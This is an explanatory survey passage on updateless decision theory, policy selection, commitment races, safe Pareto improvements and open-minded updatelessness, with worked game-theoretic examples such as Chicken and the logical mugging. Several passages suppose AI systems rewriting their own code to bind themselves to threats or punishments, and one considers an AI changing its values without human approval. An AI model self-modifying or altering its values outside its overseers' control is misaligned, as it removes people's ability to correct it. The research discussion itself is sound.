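| Money, and the agent dances | 40% | $900 |
| Money, and the agent does not dance | 10% | $1,000 |

Dancing is worth $450 and not dancing $500, but a natural way to evaluate the two policies ranks them in the wrong order. It evaluates dancing by conditioning on the statement "if there is money, the agent dances". In ordinary logic, this rules out only the last row, so the probability of money becomes 0.4/0.9, or 44%, and dancing seems to be worth $400. The statement "if there is money, the agent does not dance" rules out only the middle row, so the probability of money falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%, and not dancing seems to be worth $167. The agent therefore dances, as if refusing to dance would make the money less likely.

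The agent could instead hold the probability of the money at 50% and change only the probability of dancing when the money is there. This gives the right answer here but the wrong one in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the policy does affect the chance of finding money. A table of probabilities like the one above does not distinguish the two problems.

The proposed repair adds propositions about what the agent's code would return if it saw the money. These are true or false even in worlds where no money appears. They are independent of the money in the dance problem but correlated with it in the transparent-box problem, so the agent can now treat the two problems differently. But the agent still needs beliefs about that correlation, and the repair does not explain where they come from. Wei Dai remarked that his original theory already contained statements of this kind and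 had relied on a future theory of logical uncertainty to handle them.

### Policy selection

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a way to get much of what people wanted from logical updatelessness by using a logical inductor twice. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time, to day *f*(*n*), and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes a set of beliefs and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor on to the much later day *n*, gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen program and does what the program returns. If *f*(*n*) is the natural logarithm of *n*, then on day 1,000,000 the agent acts on a policy it chose using its beliefs from day 14. What it has worked out since then can affect its act only in the way the policy allows.

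The agent also occasionally chooses a policy at random. Without this exploration, it might falsely believe that a good policy would be disastrous, never try it, and so never correct the belief.

In the logical mugging, this agent comes to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute by day *f*(*n*). In the plain bet, it can select the policy of betting on whatever its later beliefs favour. Demski also applied the method to Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute more than the predictor. An agent that works out the prediction before choosing takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty. If the predictor keeps computing until some day between *f*(*n*) and *n*, it can repeat the short calculation by which the agent selected its policy and respond to the result. On day *f*(*n*) the agent does not yet know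 the prediction, and it can see that a policy of taking only the closed box will lead the predictor to fill it.

The agent also handles XOR blackmail correctly. In this problem, a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent that follows EDT pays, since paying is evidence that there has been no disaster. But the disaster is equally likely under either policy according to the early beliefs. A policy of paying only ensures that the letter arrives when there is no disaster, so the agent chooses to refuse.

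In another case, a creator inspects the agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to not existing. The agent selects planting if, on day *f*(*n*), it has not yet inferred that it exists. If its axioms include a description of itself, it may know this too early to select planting.

Demski doubted that the method could solve Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent can stay where it is, for a value of 5, or cross a bridge, for a value of 10. If the agent crosses as an act of random exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and the value is 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge, so crossing would lead to 0. The agent can use this reasoning to prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system of arithmetic that proves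 this about a statement also proves the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays where it is, even if it began by believing that the bridge was safe. Slowing down *f* only delays when the proof is found.

Demski had not checked this argument in detail. Paul Christiano commented that he did not believe it, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money wanted to cross. Demski thought such a trader would lose its money as soon as the inductor's theorem prover showed that crossing was bad, but agreed that someone should examine the point more carefully.

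He called the method "just a dirty trick", because it depends on choosing *f* well and offers no guidance on how to do so. The method also locks the agent into its early choice of policy. A clever policy may consider what other policies would do and imitate a better one, but the agent does not keep thinking about which policy to have.

### Two types of updatelessness

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) introduced the terms "all-upside", for cases like the hitchhiker's, and "mixed-upside", for cases like the mugging. Agent Simulates Predictor is all-upside because the agent that takes one box is itself better off in the situation where it chooses. In a mixed-upside case, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, so whether the exchange is good depends on how much weight the prior gives that self.

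Nearly everyone agrees on the probabilities for a fair coin, but the probability an agent gives to a logical fact changes as it thinks. *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and raises the question of how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should apply before it decides. With the sums used here, the answer can change twice. Suppose the number has 100 digits and the agent gets $10,000 if it is prime, provided it would have paid $100 if it was not. Paying is worthwhile if the agent gives primality a probability above about 0.99%. About 0.43% of numbers that size are prime, so an agent that knows only the length refuses. If it notices that the number is odd, the probability doubles to 0.87%, which is still too low. If it also notices that the number is not divisible by 3, the probability rises to 1.3%, and it pays.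 If a full test then shows that the number is not prime, it refuses again.

An agent that knows only the length could also choose a more detailed policy of checking for the factors 2 and 3 and paying only if it finds neither. If the predictor holds the results of those checks fixed, this policy is worth more than always refusing. But the agent then has to know which calculations the predictor holds fixed, and the same question caused trouble for universal inductors.

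How the predictor chose the fact also matters. A commenter discussed a predictor that asks for a dollar because the second prime number is not 4. Nobody should pay if the predictor searched for a false statement to collect the money. But if it drew the statement by a process that was just as likely to produce a true one, paying could be part of a policy that does well on average, even though the agent knows immediately that this statement is false.

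The exact weights matter much less in all-upside cases, because the better policy is better in the situation the agent is in. *Two Types of Updatelessness* therefore suggests that the two kinds of case may need separate mechanisms, with a strong guarantee for all-upside cases and a compromise for mixed ones. Opponents in the discussion replied that an agent that expects a counterfactual mugging tomorrow will accept an offer today to turn itself into one that pays, so an agent that can rewrite itself will not keep a theory that ignores mixed-upside cases.

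### Choosing a successor early

One participant in the same discussion tried to make the logical mugging precise using proofs of different lengths. The agent can find only short proofs, while the predictor can find medium ones, which are enough to work out what the agent will do. Settling the digit takes a long proof. Under these assumptions the agent pays, because it can prove that paying yields −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other. But this is a poor reason to pay, because the agent cannot work out what would happen if it refused. It does not know that settling the digit takes a long proof, so as far as it can tell, a medium proof might settle the digit in such a way that the predictor rewards everybody.

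The reply was that a logical inductor could learn from experience, or from assumptions used in cryptography, that digits of this kind are hard. The participant then suggested a simple design in which the agent spends a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program with high expected utility under the inductor's beliefs, and then runs it. In the plain bet the successor would compute the digit, and in the mugging it would pay. This is policy selection described as self-modification. A table of acts for every possible theorem would be far too large for the early agent to write out, so it has to hand control to a program that will come to know much more than it does.

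Selecting a policy on day *f*(*n*) works like making a commitment. The EDT agent that converted itself at noon on Monday paid only on coins it had not seen by then, and a policy-selecting agent likewise pays only on digits it has not computed by day *f*(*n*). If it stops thinking and selects a policy too late, it already knows the facts it would have done better to ignore, and it is too late to commit. If it stops too early, its beliefs may be so poor that it selects a foolish policy, which it will carry out even after it has learned enough to see the mistake. The agent needs no further device to hold it to its choice when it works out facts after day *f*(*n*), though it might well want a device that could release it.

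A slower *f* makes the agent pay on easier digits, but Demski saw a real drawback, because the agent must then take more outlandish possibilities seriously. In a much later comment, Richard Ngo proposed using still earlier beliefs, from day *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how to use those of day *f*(*n*). Martín Soto replied that extra stages give some protection, but the same trade-off remains at the earliest stage. He argued that an agent could know exactly which facts to ignore only if it had already thought about them or had a lucky prior.

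## Commitment races between updateless agents, 2019 to 2026

The predictors in the earlier cases forecast what the agent will do and respond by a fixed rule. Other agents have their own aims and may choose a policy by guessing at the agent's policy. An agent that settles its policy early to avoid learning too much may meet another agent that has done the same for the same reason.

### Chicken

The usual example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either dare (keep going) or swerve. The table gives the payoffs to one driver, with the small loss when both swerve set at 0.5:

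| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This driver swerves | −0.5 | −1 |
| This driver dares | 0 | −10 |

A driver who knows whether the other will dare or swerve does best to do the opposite. One who isn't sure should dare only if the other has less than about a 5% chance of daring.

Now suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window while Bob is watching. She can no longer swerve, so Bob has to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. He swerves, and Alice gets 0. If Bob had thrown his wheel out first, he would have got 0 and Alice −1, so each of them has a reason to hurry. If they both throw their wheels out before either has seen the other do it, neither can swerve, and they crash.

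### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that consequentialists, a common kind of agent, will tend to get into such contests. By consequentialists he meant agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. A consequentialist will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, however malicious, unless it has a reputation to protect. For example, a child who gives a bully lunch money can expect more bullying, which is often reason enough to refuse. But when the stakes are high or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can largely control what a consequentialist does afterwards.

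An agent can go "first" even if it decides later. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and a consequentialist yields to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Suppose Alice works out on Monday that on Thursday Bob will adopt a policy of always daring, whatever she does. She therefore decides to swerve. Alice decided three days earlier, but Bob went first in Kokotajlo's sense because her choice depended on his and not the other way around.

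Kokotajlo wrote that becoming updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once, so consequentialists have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. But no real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and about what other programs will do before it fixes its policy. Demski's policy-selecting agent faced the same choice when it picked an early day to stop thinking. In a race, an agent that waits also risks discovering a commitment it would rather not have known about. Kokotajlo thought the pressure was especially intense in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate and can only reason about or simulate each other. An agent cannot bluff there because others can follow its thoughts.

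Martín Soto argued that updateless agents can race because neither knows the result of its calculation in advance. He was answering a LessWrong reader who had objected that such an agent doesn't make its decision at a particular time, since its calculation only reveals what the decision was always going to be. Soto replied that while an agent is still reasoning, it may believe that its choice affects what the other agent will do. It can then go first by deciding after less thought, though its strategy will be less considered.

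An updateless agent is not a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, because its policy in a game of Chicken may be to drive straight no matter what it learns about the other driver. That makes it hard to bully, but two such agents can crash when they meet.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

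The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ considerably. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide, and Bob has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of the most they could gain, which is $100 for Alice and $50 for Bob, so she gets $66.67 and he gets $33.33. If Alice has committed herself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and Bob to Nash's, their demands add up to $116.67. Each sees the other as a bully and has promised to punish bullies, so they end up in conflict even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

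Kokotajlo argued that even capable agents might commit unwisely, because the incentive to commit early would lead them to do so before they were wise enough. They might then overlook a danger that a human reader can see. Each agent benefits from committing sooner, even though all of them would benefit if everyone learned more first.

Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He answered that people cannot bind themselves nearly as firmly as an AI system that can alter its own code. Other parties may also find such a system's commitments easier to believe and have less power to retaliate against it, and the system may not expect that giving in once will invite further threats. He added that people do fight, especially where no authority can stop them. Another objection is that an AI system that falls for "commit now, before the others do"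 would fall for many similar arguments, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to count on it.

He was not certain the problem was serious. He also said he had resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was now glad he'd had no way to make the resolution binding.

One commenter suggested that a driver could defeat the steering wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, since throwing out the wheel gains nothing if the other driver can't see it. Kokotajlo replied that the drivers could still crash, because each has to guess whether the other will wear a blindfold, and both may guess wrong.

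### What an agent lets its act depend on

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes the difficulty as a trade-off for every fact an agent might learn. If the agent lets its act depend on the fact, it can respond better to its situation, but another agent that anticipates this can influence the act. In Chicken, a driver who dares if the other swerves and swerves if the other dares will never crash. But if Alice knows that Bob has this policy, she will dare and leave him with −1. If Bob's policy is always to dare, she can't influence him, but he will crash into anyone else with the same policy.

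Bob can learn about Alice's move without seeing it. Thinking about what she is likely to do amounts to a rough simulation of her, and he can infer something about her incentives from even elementary game theory. An agent with only vague opinions about its opponent may therefore conclude that it should stop thinking and commit.

Suppose that Alice and Bob each give a 95% probability to the other learning of a commitment in time and giving way. Each then expects a payoff of 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 from committing to dare, and only −1 from remaining flexible, because the other would take advantage of it. They both commit, and both get −10, even though each calculated correctly from its prior. Neither would accept a device that forced it to stay flexible, since each expects flexibility to lower its payoff by 0.5. The argument that an updateless agent has no use for such a device concerns the agent's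 expected payoff, and here both agents' expectations are wrong.

Soto argued that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use, because the rule for deciding meets the same problem. Suppose Bob ignores Alice's commitments unless he discovers that she is certain to dare. Alice then has a reason to make herself certain to dare. She can steer Bob whenever his rule depends on what he learns about her, and otherwise he has in effect already decided by his prior.

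Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had invented a related theory called timeless decision theory, disputed this picture of an updateless agent as afraid of information. He replied that a rational agent should never need to avoid learning something unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing. In his view, updatelessness protects an agent from harmful information, because the agent responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. In the logical mugging, for instance, an updateless agent can compute the digit and still pay.

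Soto agreed with this account and said that his frightened agent had perhaps been an unfair caricature. An updateless agent may choose a policy that depends on what it learns. But it has to decide in advance which facts should affect its action and how, and no rule for this is right for every prior. Agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, much as agents with different ideas of fairness make incompatible demands. This seems right about Chicken, where Alice can learn everything about Bob and still crash into him if the policy that looked best by her prior was to dare whatever she learned.

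Another participant proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but should update on whatever they compute. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and races would end reasonably. Such an agent would refuse to pay in the logical mugging, but if it expected many such cases, it could commit itself in advance, for example by building another agent to act for it. Explicit commitments would then be useful again, to make up for the agent being only partly updateless. Soto doubted this would be enough. The agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, so it might choose badly, and other agents might not give up the advantage of ignoring what they compute.

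Greater intelligence may not help either. Soto compared the problem to playing Go. Beating a human champion is a task of fixed difficulty, so a sufficiently capable program can do it, but beating a copy of itself gets no easier as the program improves. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a larger share for themselves. He allowed that coordination might improve faster, but he saw this as an assumption that needs an argument.

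### Refusing unfair demands

Yudkowsky thought that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. In his example, two people divide $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If he considers $5 fair and the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so demanding more than $5 gains them nothing. If they demanded $9, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing to the demand beforehand doesn't change his response.

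Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably handle such cases well. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's agent is not a consequentialist in his sense, since it sometimes turns down money because of how an offer came about. But he was not confident that the AI systems people build will reason this way, because experts asked to explain rationality would probably offer CDT, EDT or the best-response reasoning of standard game theory.

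The policy gives the other person a reason to ask for less, so it works best on people who respond to such reasons. Soto described an opponent that uses the same method one level up, punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Even without such an opponent, honest disagreement costs money. If Alice sincerely believes that $6 is her fair share and will not take less, Bob refuses about one time in six, and both get nothing. On average they lose about $1.67 between them, which is wasteful but much better than a war.

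Wei Dai had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and was less sure that it has a solution, even in theory. He did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning about this one game or build it into a decision theory, even informally. He thought that everyone might instead try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or end up in some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to describe properties that a solution should have, and that he did not know how to resolve the underlying problem.

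### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that agents that bargain by simulating each other do not need to rush to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the essay, an agent must commit before it simulates the other, and before it has spent so much computing power on its decision that the other can no longer simulate it. The essay holds that neither deadline is urgent, so both agents can think about bargaining for as long as they need, commit, and then simulate each other.

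The agents may still commit to incompatible demands, so the essay has them commit to graded penalties. Suppose each side wants 51% of a pie. Each promises to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half point for every point its own share falls below 51%. They start with 50% each and cut each other down to 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share. This leaves both with 48%, and the larger shortfall triggers further cuts. The process settles at 47% each, because 49 − ½ × (51 − 47) = 47. With this small overlap in their demands, each side loses three points instead of everything.

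The additional penalty deters greedy demands. If agents only cut greedy opponents down to 49%, an opponent would risk nothing by demanding 70%, since it would get 49% at worst and 70% if it met an agent that gave in.

Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent following this plan could add an exception and yield to any opponent that made itself immovable before realising that the agent would yield. The exception seems to have no downside. It cannot encourage opponents to become immovable, because it excludes those who did so in response to it. But if many agents add the exception, making oneself immovable without thinking about the consequences becomes a winning strategy, and the commitment race resumes. The author still thought that graded penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

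The essay also acknowledges the practical difficulty of thinking carefully about bargaining without picturing an opponent accurately enough to be influenced by it. Kokotajlo had similarly suggested that an agent could go on thinking in general but put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good way of bargaining. That is a small commitment about what to think about, and it seems much safer than fixing a demand early.

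### Commitments that come back

The proposed Boomerang protocol deals with races by delaying commitments. It needs a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or an international body, to record when each party publishes a commitment. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals that decision once the delay is over. A later commitment can depend on the final decision about an earlier one, but normally not the other way round.

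In Chicken, this is like a discarded steering wheel flying back after a minute, giving the driver one last chance to catch it. Alice throws hers out one second into the game. Bob doesn't notice and throws his out a second later. During the next minute, they both discover what happened. Alice seals a decision to let her wheel go, and Bob seals a decision to catch his unless she catches hers. So Alice dares and gets 0, while Bob swerves and gets −1.

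The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise the drivers would race to prove that they would not back down. The protocol also lets anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment, so Alice can't safely show hers to Bob. He could still dare unconditionally and hope that she backs down, but they both know that she was first, and only he can make his decision depend on hers.

An optional rule lets Alice make her decision depend on Bob's later one, so they can bargain. In the proposal's example, which uses different payoffs, Alice gains 10 by daring and Bob loses 20 by swerving. Bob offers to stop if she does too, declare publicly that she is the tougher driver, and pay her 1. She then gains 11 and he loses only 1.

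This system could be useful to updateless agents. When Alice and Bob each assigned a 5% chance to a crash, committing to dare was worth −0.5. Suppose the protocol turned every such crash into a win for one driver and a swerve for the other, with each equally likely to win, and changed nothing else. Committing would then be worth 0.05 × (−0.5) = −0.025, so each driver should be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.475 to use the protocol. The argument that outside devices are worthless to an updateless agent does not apply here, because the protocol also restricts the other driver.

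The protocol works only if parties find commitments made outside it less convenient or less credible. Parties might also get around the seal by announcing a decision and paying a trusted go-between to submit it. The protocol cannot help agents that only simulate each other, because they have no shared record of who committed first.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, on another remedy. DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand. It might not help to add an escape clause under which each would drop its demand if it discovered a conflict. Each may fear that the other would exploit the clause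 by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

A safe Pareto improvement keeps the parties' demands the same but makes conflict less harmful. Let **p** be the list of programs the parties would have used to bargain, and *f*(**p**) the list after some agreed change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every **p** in a given range, no party does worse under *f*(**p**) than under **p**. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair split is. For example, they might agree to bargain exactly as before but, if the talks fail, to simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting.

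The agenda also gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under the agreement, they make the same incompatible demands. When the talks break down, each proposes that they both try to seize control without doomsday devices, so they still fight, but less destructively.

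The idea began with surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann published the first account in 2017, and Oesterheld later developed the more general idea. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something that does not otherwise matter to it, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a certain size. Suppose it gives in to threats to make the sphere exactly as readily as to threats against what it really values, and making the sphere is slightly cheaper than carrying out those other threats. A blackmailer will then threaten to make the sphere. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, nothing the agent really values is harmed.

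Parties must also want to join such an agreement, and in Chicken they might not. Suppose the drivers agree that whenever both would have dared, they will stop and each pay a fine instead of crashing. If the fine were only 0.3, a driver who expected the other to dare would do better by daring than by swerving, which costs 1. To remove this incentive to dare, the fine must be at least 1. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that submit programs able to respond to each other's programs. It gives conditions under which each agent prefers to take part and no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

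Even a fine of 1 can leave the drivers worse off if they know about it when they choose. If each still dares 5% of the time, the agreement raises their expected payoff from about −0.524 to −0.501. But without the risk of a crash, daring is never worse than swerving. If both therefore always dare, they get −1 each, which is worse than with no agreement. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

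The agenda describes two conditions that might prevent it. The first is that an agent must demand the same as it would if the other party did not take part. The second is that it must demand the same as it would if it had known beforehand that the other party would not take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other would not, meets the first condition and fails the second. Whether the second condition is necessary remains an open question. It is also unknown what happens when one party commits before the other, since the 2025 results assume that the parties commit independently.

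Someone in the discussion of the agenda thought that capable agents would solve the problem without any of this, by following a policy such as Yudkowsky's that never rewards threats. DiGiovanni agreed that an opponent who knew about the policy would have no reason to commit to a threat, but replied that the opponent may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. Soto had pointed out the same gap between priors.

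These agreements therefore require a good policy that the other party can check. In the framework of DiGiovanni and colleagues, each agent can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which is much more than most contracts reveal. An updateless agent may need no help to keep such an agreement, but it still needs a way to prove that it will. The agenda sets aside the claim that UDT makes commitments unnecessary, and treats resolving to decide by UDT as itself a commitment.

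DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule them out by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI system ever to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes testing current models for a tendency to endorse commitments of this kind. An agent that became updateless before it had ever conceived of a surrogate goal might also have ruled one out by accident, by fixing a policy that did not account for the possibility.

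## Revising a commitment after thinking of new possibilities, 2023

An agent that has considered surrogate goals and thinks they probably won't work still gives them some weight in its prior, and its policy takes that weight into account. The prior of an agent that has never heard of them doesn't include them at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, asked what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of such a possibility after fixing its policy. They worried that early general-purpose AI systems, under pressure from a commitment race, might commit before they had thought of something important, such as the other side's idea of fairness.

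### Being unsure and being unaware

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew illustrates the difference between learning evidence and thinking of a new possibility with someone guessing the politics of a friend, Jan. The guesser gives a probability of 3/12 to Jan being a liberal, 2/12 to a centrist and 7/12 to a conservative. On learning that Jan is not a conservative, a Bayesian drops that case and rescales the others to 3/5 and 2/5. Now suppose the guesser learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept of a leftist, a kind of change philosophers call awareness growth. The three old probabilities already add up to one, so conditioning on evidence can never raise the new possibility above zero. The guesser has to take some probability from the old possibilities, and Bayes' rule doesn't settle how much.

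An ideal agent might avoid the problem by giving some weight to every possible world-program from the start. Agents with limited computing power can't do this, and they may discover possibilities late, like a player who learns of a crucial rule midway through a board game. If the rule forbids the player's planned move, the plan gives no guidance. Even if the move is still legal, the player chose it without understanding the situation it was for.

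Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways an updateless agent can respond to a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to its plan. This makes the agent dynamically consistent, but it needs a fallback in case the plan becomes impossible, such as following the nearest plan that is still possible. An open-minded agent thinks back to what they call time 0, the moment from whose standpoint it became updateless. It asks what prior it should have held then over all the possibilities it now knows of. It then adopts the policy that looks best by that prior, choosing only among policies consistent with what it has already done.

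Revising the prior in this way differs from updating on evidence. An open-minded agent adds the new possibility to its prior, but doesn't make it more probable because of what the agent has observed since time 0.

### Alice and the predictor

In the main example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. A normal predictor knows her policy and chooses the best reply to it. If she would swerve after seeing the predictor dare, it dares and she gets −1. If she would dare whatever she saw, it swerves and she gets 0. So her best policy against a normal predictor is to dare whatever she sees.

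Another type of predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type crazy, but such a predictor need not be irrational. It might have committed itself to a demand it considers fair, or it might have evolved a liking for crashes. The type also includes predictors who dare by mistake. Let *p* be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Her two serious options are then worth the following:

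| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should therefore swerve when the predictor dares if *p* is greater than 1/10, and dare regardless if *p* is smaller. At *p* = 5%, she dares even after seeing the predictor dare, although she can work out that she is about to crash, because a normal predictor would have swerved. She accepts the loss for the same reason that the agent in the counterfactual mugging pays on heads.

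This calculation assumes that Alice had both types in mind at time 0. Suppose instead that she had never conceived of a crazy predictor. She is then certain that always daring will make the predictor swerve, and she adopts that policy. The predictor dares anyway. Nothing in her picture of the game could explain this, and as she looks for an explanation she thinks of the crazy type. (She might equally have suspected that her eyes had deceived her, but the example leaves that out.)

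If Alice is closed-minded, she dares as planned, and if the predictor really is crazy, they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what *p* should have been at time 0. If she decides that she should have considered the two types equally likely, she swerves, because always daring was worth −5 by that prior. If she settles on a *p* of 5% instead, she dares.

### Daring in order to be thought crazy

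A normal predictor knows what Alice would do if she had never thought of crazy predictors, and what she would do once she had. If the new idea would make her swerve, the predictor dares to give her the idea. Alice then gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have got 0, because the predictor would have known that daring was useless.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if two conditions hold for some prior and some type of adversary. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of new possibilities. Second, the policies the agent then considers best do strictly worse against that adversary than the ones it considered best before, with both judged by the revised prior. Alice is exploitable whenever her revised *p* is above 1/10, because she gets −1 from a normal predictor where her old policy would have got 0.

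She can protect herself only by being ready to dare even after the new idea has occurred to her. But if *p* is above 1/10, that policy is worth less than −1 by her revised prior. So no policy in this game is both optimal by the revised prior and safe from exploitation. Macé and colleagues conclude that updateless agents whose awareness can grow don't always have a way to get both properties. They define two versions of open-mindedness, each of which secures one of the two.

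Under *ex-ante optimal* open-minded updatelessness, the agent revises its prior each time its awareness grows and switches to the available policy that is best under the new prior, even if this lets others exploit it. Under *unexploitable* open-minded updatelessness, the agent does the same unless the switch would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Alice's game, an agent of this second kind always dares.

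They prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the other one "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". The payoffs support this preference. If Alice swerves when the predictor dares, she loses 1 if the predictor is normal and saves 9 if it is crazy, so swerving is better on average when *p* is above 1/10. If her revised prior sets *p* at one half, the unexploitable version gives her an expected payoff of −5, which is 4 less than she would get by swerving, in order to prevent a normal predictor from taking 1. If she wants the best policy under the revised prior, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her.

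In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors added that open-mindedness gives Alice the same result she would have had if she had known about both types from the start. With *p* at one half, she would have planned to swerve when the predictor dared, and a normal predictor would have dared.

Kokotajlo, who had described commitment races four years earlier, objected that agents could race to commit to outlandish strategies, expecting others to hear of them, add them to their priors and yield. The reply was that open-mindedness gives an agent's opponents a reason to reveal only possibilities that the agent would have wanted to know about from the start.

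That reply seems right when the agent ends up with the whole picture, but an opponent may be able to reveal only part of it. Suppose there is also a bluffer, who dares at first but swerves if Alice keeps going, and that the right prior is 60% normal, 8% crazy and 32% bluffer. If Alice considers all three types, she values always daring at −0.8, so she dares and a normal predictor swerves. But if the predictor's dare makes her think of the crazy type and not the bluffer, and she keeps the ratio of 60 to 8 between normal and crazy, *p* is about 12%. Always daring now seems worth about −1.2, so she swerves. The normal predictor gains because Alice has thought of the crazy type but not the bluffer; if she had thought of both, she would have kept daring.

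### Which prior she should have had

Alice's choice depends on *p*, a probability she never actually assigned. Macé and colleagues assume the agent already has a theory of how to set priors. They don't supply a method for finding *p*, but they mention a few candidate theories. The agent might divide probability equally among the hypotheses, favour simple or natural ones, or consider what kinds of evolutionary process would have shaped its opponents. Macé and colleagues use equal division for Alice only as an unrealistic illustration.

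When an agent's awareness grows, a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism requires it to keep the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses unchanged. This doesn't help Alice, because she had only one hypothesis about the predictor's type, and the rule doesn't determine how much probability a new one should get. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argued that the rule fails as a general principle and that no plausible restriction would fix it.

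Pettigrew also rejects reverse Bayesianism, using a case that closely resembles the open-minded agent's reasoning. Someone gives probabilities of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. They might reasonably move to one quarter for each of the four positions, reasoning that they would have set their prior this way if they had known of all four from the start. This raises the probability that Jan is some kind of liberal from a third to a half, although they have learned nothing about Jan.

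The same thing could happen to Alice. If she divides probability equally between "normal" and "crazy", *p* is 1/2 and she swerves. If she instead divides it equally among "crazy" and ten kinds of normal predictor, *p* is 1/11 and she dares. Her commitment depends on how finely she happens to classify her opponents.

Pettigrew examined what six arguments for Bayesian updating imply about awareness growth. They all support the same rule for new evidence, but their implications for new possibilities differ. Some place no constraint on the new probabilities, some place a fairly modest one, and others require the agent to stay implausibly close to its old beliefs. He concluded that rationality constrains the response to awareness growth much less than the response to evidence. Philosophers who think that any body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities can avoid this conclusion, because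 on their view there is a fact about what Alice should have believed at time 0. Anyone else has to allow that two open-minded agents with the same history could reasonably revise the same commitment differently.

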